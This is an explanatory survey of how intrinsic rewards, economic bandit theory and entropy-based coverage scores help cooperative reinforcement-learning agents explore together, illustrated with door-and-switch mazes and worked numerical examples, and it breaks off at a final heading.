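# Rewarding cooperating agents for helping one another explore in multi-agent reinforcement learning

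## Why agents that explore separately can fail as a team

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. It adjusts its policy, the rule by which it picks actions, to collect more reward. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn in the same environment. When the agents are cooperative, they all receive the same reward, the team reward, as might robots sharing a warehouse or drones looking for survivors. A team can learn only from rewards it has found, so when rewards are rare, researchers add an intrinsic reward, an artificial bonus given during training for trying unfamiliar things. Some of these bonuses depend only on each agent's own exploration. Others reward an agent for helping a teammate reach something new, for influencing a teammate's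 choices, or for searching where its teammates do not.

### The cooperative problem

The usual mathematical model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) defines it by a set of agents, a set of states of the world, and, for each agent, a set of actions and a set of possible observations. When the agents take a joint action (one action each), probabilities determine the next state and what each agent observes. The agents share a single reward function, which depends on the state and the joint action. No agent sees the state, so each must act on its own history of observations and actions. A solution is a joint policy, one rule per agent, that maximises the expected total team reward.

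Even small problems have an enormous number of joint policies. Suppose two agents each have five actions and two possible observations, and act for four steps. Each agent can face 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 observation histories, and a deterministic policy fixes one action for each, so each agent has 5^15, or about 30 billion, possible policies. Together, the two agents have the square of that, roughly 9 × 10^20 joint policies. Amato notes that finding the best one is NEXP-complete, which means that the effort grows roughly doubly exponentially in the worst case. The corresponding problem for a single agent that sees the whole state takes only polynomial time.

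In centralised training, the learning algorithm uses all agents' observations and actions, and often the true state, although each agent later acts only on its own observations. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019), which introduced a widely used set of battle tasks, explains that this is possible because learning mostly happens in a simulator or laboratory, where the extra information is available. In decentralised training, each agent learns from its own experience and the team reward. The difference matters for intrinsic rewards because a bonus that depends on what a teammate has just seen can be computed only if that information is shared.

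### What chance can find

A sparse reward is zero almost everywhere. In *MIR*, for example, Chen, Luo and colleagues (2025) built mazes where the team receives a reward of 2 − t/T if all agents have reached the goal by step t, out of a maximum of T steps, and zero at any other time.

Suppose that success requires choosing the right one of five actions four times in a row. One agent acting at random succeeds on average once in 5^4 = 625 tries. If two agents must both succeed on the same try, they do so by chance once in 625² = 390,625 tries, and three agents do so once in about 244 million. The numbers grow this fast because the agents must succeed at the same time. If two agents could each complete their own sequence separately and keep the result, both would be done after about 940 tries on average.

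Agents can also learn to avoid the best joint action because it goes badly when only one of them tries it. *Joint Intrinsic Motivation for Coordinated Exploration in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Toquebiau, Benamar and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a game of three actions, A, B and C. Both agents do best by choosing A, but an agent that chooses A alone gets a very bad result. For example, the team might score 10 if both choose A, −10 if only one does, and 5 if neither does. Against a teammate who still picks at random, A yields −3.3 on average and B yields 0, so each agent learns to avoid A. A becomes the better choice only if the teammate picks it more than 3/7 of the time. This problem is called relative overgeneralisation. More training does not fix it, because the less often one agent picks A, the worse A becomes for the other.

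Agents that explore separately can also duplicate each other's work. Iqbal and Sha (2019), in *Coordinated Exploration via Intrinsic Rewards for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a search-and-rescue team whose members, each following its own curiosity, search the same areas. They add that in some tasks it is safer to travel as a group than to split up.

### Paying for novelty

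Most intrinsic rewards start from novelty, a number for how unfamiliar an observation is. In a small environment, a table can store n(o), the number of times an agent has seen each observation o, and the bonus is 1/n(o) or 1/√n(o). Both start at 1, but by the hundredth visit the first has fallen to 0.01 and the second to 0.1, so the square root encourages exploration for longer.

Counting works poorly with camera images or continuous positions, because hardly any observation occurs twice. The common substitute is random network distillation, which *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) introduced for single agents. It uses two neural networks. The target network has fixed random weights and turns an observation o into a list of numbers f(o). The predictor network learns to reproduce the target's output on the observations that the agent has collected.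 Novelty is the predictor's squared error, ‖f̂(o) − f(o)‖², where f̂(o) is the prediction. Networks err less on inputs that resemble their training data, so the error is small in familiar places and large in new ones. To check this, Burda and colleagues trained the predictor on images of handwritten digits, mixing zeros with one other digit. The predictor's error on new examples of that digit fell as the digit's share of the mixture rose.

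Using a random target avoids a problem with an earlier approach, which rewarded the agent for errors in predicting its next observation. Such an agent can get stuck in front of a television showing static, because static is unpredictable. The random target is a fixed function of what the agent already sees, so its output involves no chance. Scale can still cause problems, so Burda and colleagues divide the bonus by a running estimate of the spread of intrinsic returns. They also standardise the observations, because a frozen network cannot adapt to its inputs. With these measures, their best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game known for its distant rewards. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) refines the method by drawing the target's output from a normal distribution to make the bonus more consistent.

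With several agents, the standard recipe adds the bonus to the team reward:

r_i = r_team + β · r_i,int

Here r_i is the reward agent i learns from, r_i,int is its intrinsic reward, and β is the exploration weight. *Quality-Aware Exploration Budget Allocation for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Oh, Yoon and Kim, 2026) calls this sum the dominant framework, but notes that a large β lets the intrinsic reward outweigh the task, a small one leaves rare joint strategies undiscovered, and the right value varies from task to task. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration* (Son, Jung and colleagues, 2026) adds a difficulty specific to teams. When one agent explores, the team's reward drops, and its partners may learn from the drop as if their own actions had caused it and return to safer behaviour. Amato advises trying a standard method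 without any bonus first, since a poorly suited intrinsic reward can leave a team worse off than none.

### The door and the switch

*Influence-Based Multi-Agent Exploration* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) presents a puzzle that later researchers have reused many times. Two agents, A and B, start in the left room of a 30 × 30 grid. Each room has a switch, and the door between the rooms stays open only while an agent stands on one of them. The team earns its reward when both agents are in the right room. So A must stand on the left switch while B walks through, and B must then find the right switch and stand on it while A follows.

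Now suppose that each agent receives a reward of 1/n on its own nth visit to a cell, and that both have already visited every cell in the left room about 100 times. If A stays on the switch for ten more steps, it receives 1/101 + 1/102 + … + 1/110, or about 0.095. Meanwhile, B crosses ten cells of the right room that it has never visited and receives 10. A's reward is about a hundredth of B's, even though B could explore the right room only because A stayed on the switch. A would receive more by moving to any cell it has visited less often, but the door shuts as soon as A leaves the switch.

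If the agents can see whether the door is open, its first few openings are also new to A, though that novelty wears off. A far-sighted A could in principle wait for B to open the door from the other side so that A can explore the right room too. But the agents have to complete that whole sequence by chance before A can learn from it.

In practice they seem not to. Jiang, Ding and Lu (2024), in *Settling Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordinated Exploration by Novelty Sharing*, trained agents on the team reward plus their own 1/n novelty in this puzzle and in two harder ones with more rooms. The agents solved none of the three, over five runs of the basic puzzle and eight of each harder one. These were decentralised learners with a fixed amount of training, so the result does not rule out that agents rewarded for their own novelty would eventually succeed. Jiang and colleagues use the term critical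 state for a position like A's on the switch, where one agent's action decides what a teammate can reach.

### Four things a reward can pay for

Own novelty is only one of the things a designer can reward, and the door shows how it differs from the alternatives.

A reward can be based on the whole team's novelty. Jiang and colleagues approximate this by adding up all agents' individual novelties and giving each agent the total. Toquebiau and colleagues join all observations into one and measure how new the combination is. If A and B each stand in a familiar spot but have never stood in those spots at the same time, the sum is low but the joint measure is high. However, agents rewarded for joint novelty have far more to explore, since a grid of 900 cells allows 810,000 pairs of positions. In both versions, A is rewarded when B walks through the right room, but A gets the same reward whether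 or not it helped. An agent rewarded for its teammates' discoveries may also explore too little itself, which economists call free-riding.

A reward can instead be based on an agent's influence, meaning its effect on a teammate. Agent A gets some reward because B would have stayed outside without A. The mutual intrinsic reward of Chen and colleagues is a simpler, related method that rewards an agent when a teammate's observation is novel, whether or not the agent caused it.

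A diversity reward encourages each agent to differ from its teammates. In one version by Iqbal and Sha, agent i's current location gets a novelty score from each agent's record of past visits, and i receives the lowest of these scores. Agent i therefore earns little reward for going to a place that any teammate has already visited often.

The table below gives the rewards when A is on the switch, B is on a cell that neither agent has seen before, and each agent has visited every cell in the left room 100 times.

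| The reward pays for | A, on the switch | B, in the new room |
|---|---|---|
| Own novelty (1/n) | 0.01 | 1 |
| The team's novelty (sum) | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| Effect on the teammate's novelty | 0.99 | 0 |
| Difference from teammates (lowest score) | 0.01 | 1 |

A's influence reward of 0.99 is B's novelty with the door open, 1, minus the 0.01 that B would have had in the left room with the door shut. The diversity reward gives A as little as a reward for its own novelty does. It discourages duplicated search but does not help the agent at the switch. The influence reward does not discourage duplicated search. Two agents searching the same corridor without getting in each other's way earn no influence reward, so they have no reason to separate.

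### Comparing with what would have happened

Rewarding an agent for its effect on another requires a counterfactual, a comparison with what would have happened had the first agent's action, message or observation been different. *PIMAEX* (Kölle, Tochtermann and colleagues, 2025) describes how to make this comparison for agents that send each other messages. The method computes the receiver's action probabilities given the message that arrived, then recomputes them for other messages the sender could have sent and averages the recomputed probabilities. The gap between the actual and averaged probabilities is the sender's influence on the receiver's choice. The same subtraction, applied to the receiver's expected future reward, shows whether the message left the receiver better or worse off.

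An agent's measured influence depends on which alternatives its action is compared with. Say that B, waiting at the door, gets through on its next step with probability 0.8 if A is on the switch and 0 otherwise. If A stands there a quarter of the times B is waiting, B's average chance is 0.2, so A's presence adds 0.6. Once A has learned to stand there every time, the average is also 0.8 and the measured influence is zero, although B still depends on A as much as before. Wang and colleagues average over A's actual behaviour, so their bonus fades as the habit forms, and by then the team reward has to be sustaining the behaviour. Rewards based on mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one variable tells about another, also fade, because an action that never varies carries no information. Kölle and colleagues weight all the unsent messages equally, which makes the comparison independent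 of the sender's habits. *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (Aydeniz, Loftin and Tumer, 2026) replaces an agent's current observation with its previous one, as though the agent had stood still for a step.

With more than two agents, designers usually compute influence one teammate at a time and add up the results:

r_i,int = Σ_{j≠i} r_{i→j}

The term r_{i→j} is the reward agent i receives for its effect on agent j, and the sum runs over every agent j other than i. Wang and colleagues offer this pairwise reward as an approximation, because interactions within a team can often be broken down into pairs. The computation grows with the number of ordered pairs, which is 2 for two agents and 56 for eight. The sum can also reward one discovery twice. If A holds the door while B and C both enter the same new room, A is rewarded for each of them. For their largest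 task, a battle with eight units on each side, Jiang and colleagues instead measured each agent's effect on its teammates' combined novelty.

### The test worlds

Most of the experiments take place in one of five kinds of simulated world:

- Door-and-switch grids are mazes like the one above, with up to three agents and several rooms, not all of which lead to the goal.
- Overcooked is a kitchen game; in the version Jiang and colleagues use, a counter separates two cooks, who must pass ingredients and dishes across it to serve a soup.
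- Particle worlds are flat, continuous spaces in which simple moving bodies chase, block or cover, for instance three slow predators after one faster prey.
- Rover worlds scatter points of interest over a plain, and a point counts only if a set number of rovers, the coupling factor, observe it at the same time.
- SMAC, the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, has a team of units fight a computer-controlled enemy in the game *StarCraft II*, and sparse versions pay mainly or only for winning.

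## Theory of shared discovery: free-riding and the encouragement effect

Agents in the environments above usually share one reward. Economists started instead with explorers who each keep their own earnings but can all learn from one another's results. Their models are much simpler than a maze and can be solved exactly, so economists can calculate how much exploration a group loses when each member maximizes its own earnings.

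### A safe option and a risky one

*Strategic Experimentation* (Bolton and Harris, 1999) extended the standard two-armed bandit problem from one player to many. Each player repeatedly chooses between a safe option with a known average payoff and a risky option whose average payoff is either higher or lower. The risky option is good for all players or bad for all of them, and at the start nobody knows which. The players see one another's choices and payoffs. In economics, a player "experiments" when it chooses the risky option without yet knowing whether it is good or bad.

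Information is a public good in this game. Every player learns from any one player's result, and using that information leaves no less of it for the others. But only the player who experiments gives up the safe payoff. Each player would therefore prefer to let the others experiment, which is free-riding.

What Bolton and Harris call the encouragement effect works against free-riding. When a player's experiment gives a promising result, the others become more optimistic and experiment more, and the first player learns from their results. That prospect can make experimenting worthwhile for a player who would have given up alone. In Bolton and Harris's account, the player's motive is to get the others' information sooner, so the value of encouragement depends on impatience. Keller and Rady (2020), in *Undiscounted Bandit Games*, find free-riding but no encouragement among players who care as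 much about the distant future as about the present.

### The exponential model

In Bolton and Harris's game, payoffs fluctuate continually and beliefs move up and down with them, which makes the mathematics hard. Keller, Rady and Cripps (2005), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, changed how players receive information. A bad risky option never pays anything, while a good one pays lump sums at random moments, on average λ times per unit of time. These are worth g per unit of time, more than the safe payoff s. One success by any player proves that the option is good, and all players then use it forever. Until that happens, the probability p that they all assign to the option being good falls. One of the paper's examples is a new drug being tested in several countries, where the health authorities can read each other's results.

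Take s = 1 and g = 2. A player who cared only about the present would give up at p = s/g = 1/2, because below that belief the risky option pays less on average. A player who looks ahead continues for longer, since a success would double its income permanently. Let r be the discount rate, which measures impatience, and let μ = r/λ. A lone player stops at the belief

p₁* = μs / (μg + g − s)

and N players who maximise their average payoff stop at the belief given by the same formula with μ/N in place of μ. If r = λ, so that μ = 1, the lone player stops at 1/3 and a cooperating team of four at 1/6.

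Both numbers are the values of p at which the expected income given up by experimenting equals the benefit. Experimenting gives up s − gp in expected income, here 1 − 2p. The benefit to each player is the chance of a success multiplied by the lasting gain, p(g − s)/μ, which here is p. A lone player stops when 1 − 2p = p, at p = 1/3. In a team of four, each experiment benefits all four players, so the team stops when 1 − 2p = 4p, at p = 1/6.

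This greatly affects whether the players discover a good option. If they start at p = 1/2 and the option is good, a lone player abandons it half of the time and the team a fifth of the time. Keller and colleagues also give a formula for the total amount of experimenting before the players give up. If a good option succeeds once a year on average, the formula gives 0.69 player-years for the lone player and 1.61 for the team, which four players experimenting at once complete in about five months.

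If the four players are selfish, each would rather stop at a belief of 1/6 and leave the experimenting to the others, because the team's plan requires each player to give up 2/3 for a private benefit of 1/6. Keller and colleagues prove that the same problem makes every Markov equilibrium of the game inefficient. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy, and it is Markov if each player's choice depends only on the current belief. Exactly one of these equilibria is symmetric, meaning that all players use the same strategy, and in it experimentation stops at a belief of 1/3 regardless of the number of players.

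The players do not go below 1/3 because the others add nothing to the value of the last experiment. If it fails, everyone stops, so the player who made it learns nothing more from the others. If it succeeds, that player knows that the option is good and has nothing left to learn. The player therefore faces the same trade-off as it would alone. The players also cannot all stop above 1/3, because any one of them would then do better by continuing alone.

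The group also experiments slowly. In the four-player example, the formulas for the symmetric equilibrium imply that everyone experiments full-time only while the belief is above about 0.48. At 0.40, where a lone player would still experiment full-time, each of the four spends less than 5% of its time on the risky option, so together they do less than a fifth of the experimenting that the lone player would. No player ends up worse off than it would be alone, since it can always ignore the others, but most of the possible gain from working together is lost.

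Taking turns helps. Keller and colleagues construct other equilibria in which, once the players have become pessimistic, one experiments while the other free-rides, and then they swap. If they swap a finite number of times, there is still a last experimenter, so they still stop at 1/3, but they get there faster when they share the burden more evenly. With infinitely many, ever shorter turns, there is no last experimenter, and the players can gather nearly as much information as an efficient team, though more slowly. This solution may have little practical meaning, since Hörner, Klein and Rady (2021), in *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games*, treat it as an artifact of continuous time, with no equivalent when players can only change their choices at set intervals.

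People behave similarly in the laboratory. In *Bandits in the lab*, Hoelzemann and Klein (2021) had volunteers play the exponential game and found strategic free-riding, but also frequent switching and "lonely pioneers", players who experimented while the others did not.

### When a success leaves something to learn

The exponential model has free-riding but no encouragement effect. *Strategic experimentation with Poisson bandits* (Keller and Rady, 2010) gives two conditions for encouragement. Call a player who keeps experimenting past the point where a lone player would stop a pioneer. The pioneer's experiment must make the others more likely to return to the risky option, and what they then do must be valuable to the pioneer. The exponential model meets the first condition, because a success brings everyone back, but not the second, because after that success the pioneer has nothing left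 to learn from the others.

Keller and Rady therefore let the bad option pay out too, but less often than the good one, so a success suggests that an option is good without proving it. They show that in every Markov equilibrium of this game, at least one player keeps experimenting at beliefs where a lone player would stop.

Hörner and colleagues give a numerical example with five players, in which a good option pays lump sums five times as often as a bad one and payoffs also include a little continuous noise. A lone player stops experimenting when its belief that the option is good falls to 0.45, the selfish group in its symmetric equilibrium stops at 0.40, and an efficient team stops at 0.27. A lump sum that arrives when the belief is 0.40 raises it to about 0.77. At that belief all five players experiment full-time, and the player who received the lump sum is still uncertain enough to value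 what the others find. Encouragement closes less than a third of the gap between the lone player and the team. Keller and Rady find that both encouragement and the temptation to free-ride grow with the size of the group, so adding players does not simply favour exploration.

Encouragement can also arise because discoveries build on one another. *Strategic Exploration for Innovation* (Li, 2021) models innovators whose exploration adds to public knowledge. When others progress faster, better innovations come within reach sooner, so each innovator has more reason to explore. This feedback can offset much of the free-riding. A maze with several doors is closer to this model than to one with a single risky option, because each room that one agent opens gives the others more to explore.

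### Threats, secrets and conditional sharing

Hörner and colleagues attribute a good part of the inefficiency to the assumption that players look only at the current belief, rather than to the situation itself. Such players, called Markov players, cannot punish anyone because they ignore who did what. Without that restriction, the group can follow a rule under which everyone stops experimenting as soon as one player shirks. Close to the belief where an efficient team would stop, a shirker's best reply to this punishment is to play safe as well. A player who shirks therefore loses the benefit of everybody's experiments, not only its own, and so faces the same trade-off as the team.

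If payoffs contain continuous noise that carries information, as in Bolton and Harris's game, such threats can restore full efficiency. The group in the five-player example would then continue until its belief fell to 0.27. The proof covers the limit in which players can revise their choices very frequently. If information arrives only in discrete events, the result depends on how far a success moves the belief, since nobody wants to carry out the punishment after very good news. In the exponential model, the extreme case, a single success removes all uncertainty, which makes punishment impossible. The best equilibrium there still stops at the lone player's cut-off of 1/3, although the players can work at full speed until they reach it. Dropping the Markov restriction therefore removes the delay in Keller and colleagues' game but not the early stop.

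Hiding results can encourage experimentation. Renault, Solan and Vieille (2026), in *Strategic experimentation with privately observed payoffs*, study a version of the exponential game in which two players move alternately and see each other's choices but not each other's payoffs. They prove that the players experiment at least as much as they would with public results. A player who has had a success keeps using the risky option, so a partner who sees it persist cannot rule out a success and stays more optimistic than if it had seen every failure.

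Suppose, for example, that each try costs 1, that a good option pays 4 with probability 1/2, that players initially believe the option is good with probability 1/2, and that they value the next period half as much as the present one. With public results, if the first player tries and fails, the belief falls to 1/3 and both players give up, although a second try would benefit the pair. With private results, the second player hasn't seen the failure, still believes 1/2, and makes the second try. The first player then returns to the safe option, which reveals to the second that the first try failed, and the experimenting ends after two tries, the efficient number.

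Secrecy can also lead players to experiment more than is socially optimal. Renault and colleagues consider equilibria in which players draw sensible conclusions from unexpected moves and do not randomise. If the option is bad, the number of experiments in such an equilibrium falls short of the social optimum by at most two and never exceeds twice the optimum. For some starting beliefs, no such equilibrium exists, particularly when players are very patient.

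Agents can instead share results only with those who contribute. Barnea, Schlisselberg and Mansour (2026), in *Collaborating in Multi-Armed Bandits with Strategic Agents*, design a scheme for self-interested agents facing the same set of options over many rounds. In each round the agents first show which option they chose, and only those who followed the group's plan then exchange results. Checking choices first prevents an agent from taking the easy option, collecting the others' findings and then leaving. An agent that expects to do no better in the group than alone drops out for good. Barnea and colleagues prove that no agent gains by being the only one to depart from the scheme, and that the agents lose no more reward while learning than if they had all followed the plan unconditionally. With a suitable plan, each agent's loss shrinks roughly in proportion to the size of the group. The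 scheme requires that agents can verify one another's choices and rewards.

### What a shared reward changes

When partners share a reward as well as information, theory predicts that each will free-ride on both the other's effort and the information it produces. *How teams overcome free-riding in strategic experimentation* (Brütt, 2025) tested this with 384 students, who worked in pairs on a joint project. Both partners received €13 if either achieved a breakthrough, but each paid for their own effort. When partners could see each other's effort, the theory predicted first-stage effort at 10% of the maximum, while the efficient level was 100%. In the experiment, teams largely overcame free-riding, and they worked harder when partners could see each other's effort, although the theory predicted the opposite. Brütt's explanation is that people lead by example and set a norm of hard work. Software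 agents trained only to maximise reward have no obvious counterpart to this, so the result is poor evidence that they would overcome free-riding too.

Agents with a fully shared reward differ because they share the losses from experimenting as well as the information. Suppose each of the four players in the exponential game received the average of all four payoffs. At a belief of 1/6, a player's loss from experimenting would then fall from 2/3 to 1/6, which equals its gain from the information. Each player would want to keep experimenting until the point where the team should stop. In principle, a team reward therefore removes the motive for free-riding, and cooperating agents need no threats or secrets to make them explore.

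An intrinsic reward can restore the motive to free-ride. When each agent receives its own bonus on top of the team reward, the agents no longer have the same objective, and an agent rewarded for its teammates' discoveries can leave the exploring to them. A bonus shared by the whole team avoids this conflict but does not show whether a particular agent helped.

This is the credit assignment problem, and it also exists under the plain team reward. Suppose an agent's exploration adds 1 to the team's score on average, while its teammates' actions make the score vary with a standard deviation of 10. After 100 tries with exploration and 100 without, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 1.4, which is larger than the effect of exploring. Delayed rewards make the problem harder, which is why Kölle and colleagues test their method on a task where exploring raises everyone's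 later production but gives no immediate reward. The players in the economic models don't have this problem because they know the rules of the game and can calculate an experiment's value beforehand.

Coordination also remains a problem. In the three-action game, neither agent gains by moving to A alone. At the door, either agent can be the one on the switch, but they fail if both wait there or both walk away. If each picked a role at random, they would choose compatible roles only half of the time. The bandit models leave this problem out, since any player can try the risky option without help and needs the others only for information. Agents in a maze must also agree on where to look. In *Cooperative Exploration for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2021) saw this as the weakness of earlier methods, in which agents had trouble identifying states worth exploring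 and hardly coordinated their efforts to reach them.

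## Theory of team coverage: what a group of explorers should maximise

A designer can encourage agents to coordinate their search by scoring the whole group on how well it covers its surroundings. Different ways of computing this score favour different behaviour.

### State entropy

Most of this theory measures coverage by state entropy. Let d(s) be the share of its time that an agent spends in state s, averaged over many episodes (an episode is one run from start to finish). Its state entropy, in bits, is

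H(d) = −Σ_s d(s) log₂ d(s)

The entropy is zero if the agent never leaves one state, and highest if it divides its time equally among all states. An agent that spends equal time in four rooms has an entropy of 2 bits, and one that spends equal time in two rooms has 1 bit. A novelty bonus fades as places become familiar, but entropy stays high as long as the agent keeps spreading its visits across states.

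State entropy requires no task reward, so agents can maximise it before anyone has chosen a task. Zamboni, Mutti and Restelli (2025), in *Towards Unsupervised Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Task-Agnostic Exploration*, give the example of factory robots whose goals change with the market. The robots could learn to cover the factory first and then adapt to each new job. With several agents, the designer has to choose whose states to count:

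- Joint entropy treats the positions of all agents at one moment as a single state.
- Separate entropy gives each agent its own score, based only on the states it visits itself.
- Mixture entropy pools all visits and ignores who made them. With N agents, the pooled distribution is d̃(s) = (1/N) Σ_i d_i(s), where d_i is agent i's own distribution.

Suppose two agents explore four rooms. If both roam all four independently, each agent's entropy is 2 bits, and the mixture's entropy is also 2 bits. The joint entropy is 4 bits because the 16 possible pairs of rooms are equally likely. If the agents split the rooms, two each, each agent's entropy falls to 1 bit and the joint entropy falls to 2 bits, but the mixture's entropy stays at 2 bits.

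The mixture entropy is the sum of two parts:

H(d̃) = (1/N) Σ_i H(d_i) + (1/N) Σ_i D_KL(d_i ‖ d̃)

The first term is the agents' average entropy. The second is their diversity, measured using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another and is zero when they are identical. Roaming gives 2 + 0 bits and splitting gives 1 + 1, so both total 2 bits.

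### How the three scores are related

Zamboni and colleagues prove that, for any fixed behaviour of the team,

H(joint)/N ≤ average H(d_i) ≤ H(d̃) ≤ max H(d_i) + log₂ N ≤ H(joint) + log₂ N

Each step has a simple meaning:

- The joint entropy is at most the sum of the agents' own entropies. It equals the sum only if one agent's position reveals nothing about the others'.
- The mixture entropy is at least the agents' average, because diversity is never negative.
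- The mixture exceeds the highest individual entropy by at most log₂ N bits, since N agents can at best cover N equally large areas that do not overlap.
- No agent's own entropy exceeds the joint entropy, because the joint state includes that agent's position.

Zamboni and colleagues conclude that the mixture entropy is a fairly good lower bound on the joint entropy, since it can exceed the joint entropy by no more than log₂ N bits. But it can fall below the joint entropy by much more. On a 900-cell grid, two agents with the maximum mixture entropy of 9.8 bits have a joint entropy between 8.8 and 19.6 bits. The inequalities alone are therefore a weak reason to choose the mixture entropy.

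### When there are only a few episodes

A better reason is that teams often have few episodes in which to explore. Suppose there are four rooms, and two agents each visit two different rooms per episode. If both choose at random, then of the six pairs the second agent might choose, one is the same as the first agent's pair, four share one room with it and one shares none. The team therefore covers 2, 3 or 4 rooms, and 3 on average. If the agents split the rooms between them, they cover all 4 every time.

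The table compares the long-run scores with the average score when the entropy is calculated from one episode at a time.

| Score, in bits | Random, long run | Split, long run | Random, one episode | Split, one episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Separate (each agent) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mixture | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |

Only the mixture score for a single episode is higher when the agents split the rooms. The joint score for one episode is the same for both behaviours, because the team passes through only two pairs of rooms either way.

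Zamboni and colleagues give a general bound on the gap between the long-run score and the expected score over K episodes of T steps:

joint: L·T·√(2|S| ln(2T/δ) / K)

mixture: L·T·√(2|S̃| ln(2T/δ) / (N·K))

Here |S| is the number of joint states, |S̃| is the number of states for one agent, 1 − δ is the confidence level, and L limits how fast the score can change as the distribution changes. The bound for separate entropy is the same as the mixture's bound, but without the N. Two agents on a 900-cell grid have 900 times as many joint states as one agent has states, so the joint score needs 1,800 times as many episodes as the mixture score to reach the same bound.

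These are upper limits rather than typical gaps, so they are better evidence of how the error grows than of how large it is. The proof treats every agent's path as a new sample, although two agents that always walk together provide no more information than one. It also assumes a finite L, but entropy can change arbitrarily fast when a state's probability is close to zero.

### Tests in the door puzzle

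Because long-run scores can be misleading, Zamboni and colleagues trained agents directly on single-episode entropy. In their method, Trust Region Pure Exploration, the agents collect a batch of episodes and score each one. Each agent then adjusts its own policy to make high-scoring episodes more likely, and stops when the policy has changed by a set amount.

The experiment used a 10 × 10 version of the door-and-switch puzzle, with four runs and episodes of 50 steps. Agents trained on joint entropy achieved high joint entropy without covering the rooms evenly. This is possible because two agents that each stay within eight cells can form 64 pairs of positions, more than they can use in 50 steps. Agents trained on separate entropy concentrated on a limited area and had no incentive to coordinate. Agents trained on mixture entropy specialised in different areas and explored more efficiently.

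The mixture score can also reward an agent for holding the door, but only if it does so briefly. If both agents cover the same 50 cells evenly, the mixture entropy is 5.6 bits. Suppose instead that A spends ten of its 50 steps on the switch and one on each of 40 other cells, while B visits 50 cells that A never enters. The entropy rises to 6.3 bits. If A spends all 50 steps on the switch, the entropy falls to 3.8 bits, even though B still visits its 50 cells.

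Zamboni and colleagues then tested whether this exploration helps when the reward is sparse. They placed a goal worth 100 to both agents in the far corner of the closed room and trained them to reach it. With 150-step episodes, agents pre-trained on mixture entropy learned faster than agents that started with random actions, while pre-training on joint entropy made little difference. With 50-step episodes, agents pre-trained on mixture entropy learned faster and achieved better final results. Pre-training on separate entropy made learning worse, probably because it left the agents with almost fixed behaviour.

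In a second task, two agents each controlled one joint of a simulated robot arm. Without any training on the task, agents pre-trained on joint or mixture entropy did about as well as ordinary learners after 20,000 samples. Results with joint entropy varied so much that the worst were no better than a random start. The experiments support using mixture entropy for short episodes, but with four runs in two small environments, they cannot show how well it works in larger ones.

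### From a team score to individual rewards

Like any bonus shared by the whole team, the mixture score does not show who contributed what. Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021), in *Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Mixture Policies*, faced a similar problem with a single agent that switches between several policies. They compare each policy i with the pool of all the others, written −i. If D_i is the distance between the two distributions, the diversity term for policy i is

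−log(w_i + w_−i · e^(−D_i))

where w_i is the weight of policy i in the mixture and w_−i is the combined weight of the rest. With two equally weighted policies, this is zero if they behave identically and approaches 1 bit as they move apart, which is the amount that splitting the four rooms adds. Baram and colleagues then simplify the term so that each policy has its own objective:

J_i = task reward + α_i · (entropy of i's actions) + β_i · D_i

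The coefficients α_i and β_i set the strength of the two bonuses. In a team, the last term is a diversity reward that encourages agent i to be where the rest of the group is not. With eight agents, comparing each one with the rest of the group takes eight comparisons instead of 56 pairwise ones, but the agents must share their experience. The simplified reward also needs a cap, because a distance measured by KL divergence becomes infinite as soon as an agent enters a place that no teammate ever visits.

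Baram and colleagues used simulated walking robots to test a related estimate based on the entropy of actions rather than states. Mixtures did about as well as single policies. One explanation they offer is that the policies in a mixture converged on the same behaviour, even though the formula rewards diversity.

### Parallel agents in separate copies

The same mixture score applies to agents that never meet. Researchers often speed up training by running many copies of a simulator, usually with an identical agent in each. *Enhancing Diversity In Parallel Agents* (De Paola, Zamboni and colleagues, 2025) instead gives each copy its own policy and trains all the policies to maximise the entropy of their pooled visits. If m agents cover areas that do not overlap, this pooled entropy is log₂ m bits higher than the average of their individual entropies.

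Specialists also need less data. De Paola and colleagues bound the number of samples that guarantees an accurate estimate of an agent's entropy. For a fixed number of possible states, this number is proportional to H(d)² / Σ_s d(s)(1 − d(s)). The ratio is about 5.3 (4/0.75) for an agent that covers four rooms evenly and 2 (1/0.5) for one that covers two of them evenly.

De Paola and colleagues tested teams of two, four and six agents in two-room and maze worlds with 43 states, over five runs. The teams reached higher entropy and visited more distinct states than a single agent trained with the same number of trajectories. They then used the recorded data to train a new agent to reach a goal, trying each state as the goal in turn. The new agent reached far more of these goals with the team's data than with data from a single explorer or from random actions.

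Here too, the pooled score doesn't determine how much credit each agent should get. *Learning Complementary Routes for Scouting Persimmon Orchards during Shoot Growth with CoverShare* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) credits each policy with the number of states the team would no longer cover without it. If two agents split the four rooms, each gets a credit of 2. If both visit the same two rooms, each gets zero, because the other still covers them. A smaller term gives more credit for states that few policies have visited. The method then shifts exploration bonuses towards policies with more credit, keeping the total bonus unchanged.

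Over seven standard tasks, this increased the number of states visited by an average of 16.29% compared with the pooled score alone. Giving the credit to the wrong policies removed nearly all of the benefit, so unequal rewards alone do not explain the gain. In a simulated orchard, six different policies observed 17.84 sections of tree rows per inspection, compared with 8.28 for six runs of one policy. The orchard figures show the value of having different routes, but the 16.29% gain is a better measure of what Cao and colleagues added. Aydeniz and colleagues developed counterfactual conditional likelihood rewards partly because credit for joint entropy is hard to divide among agents in a shared world.

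### Seed sampling

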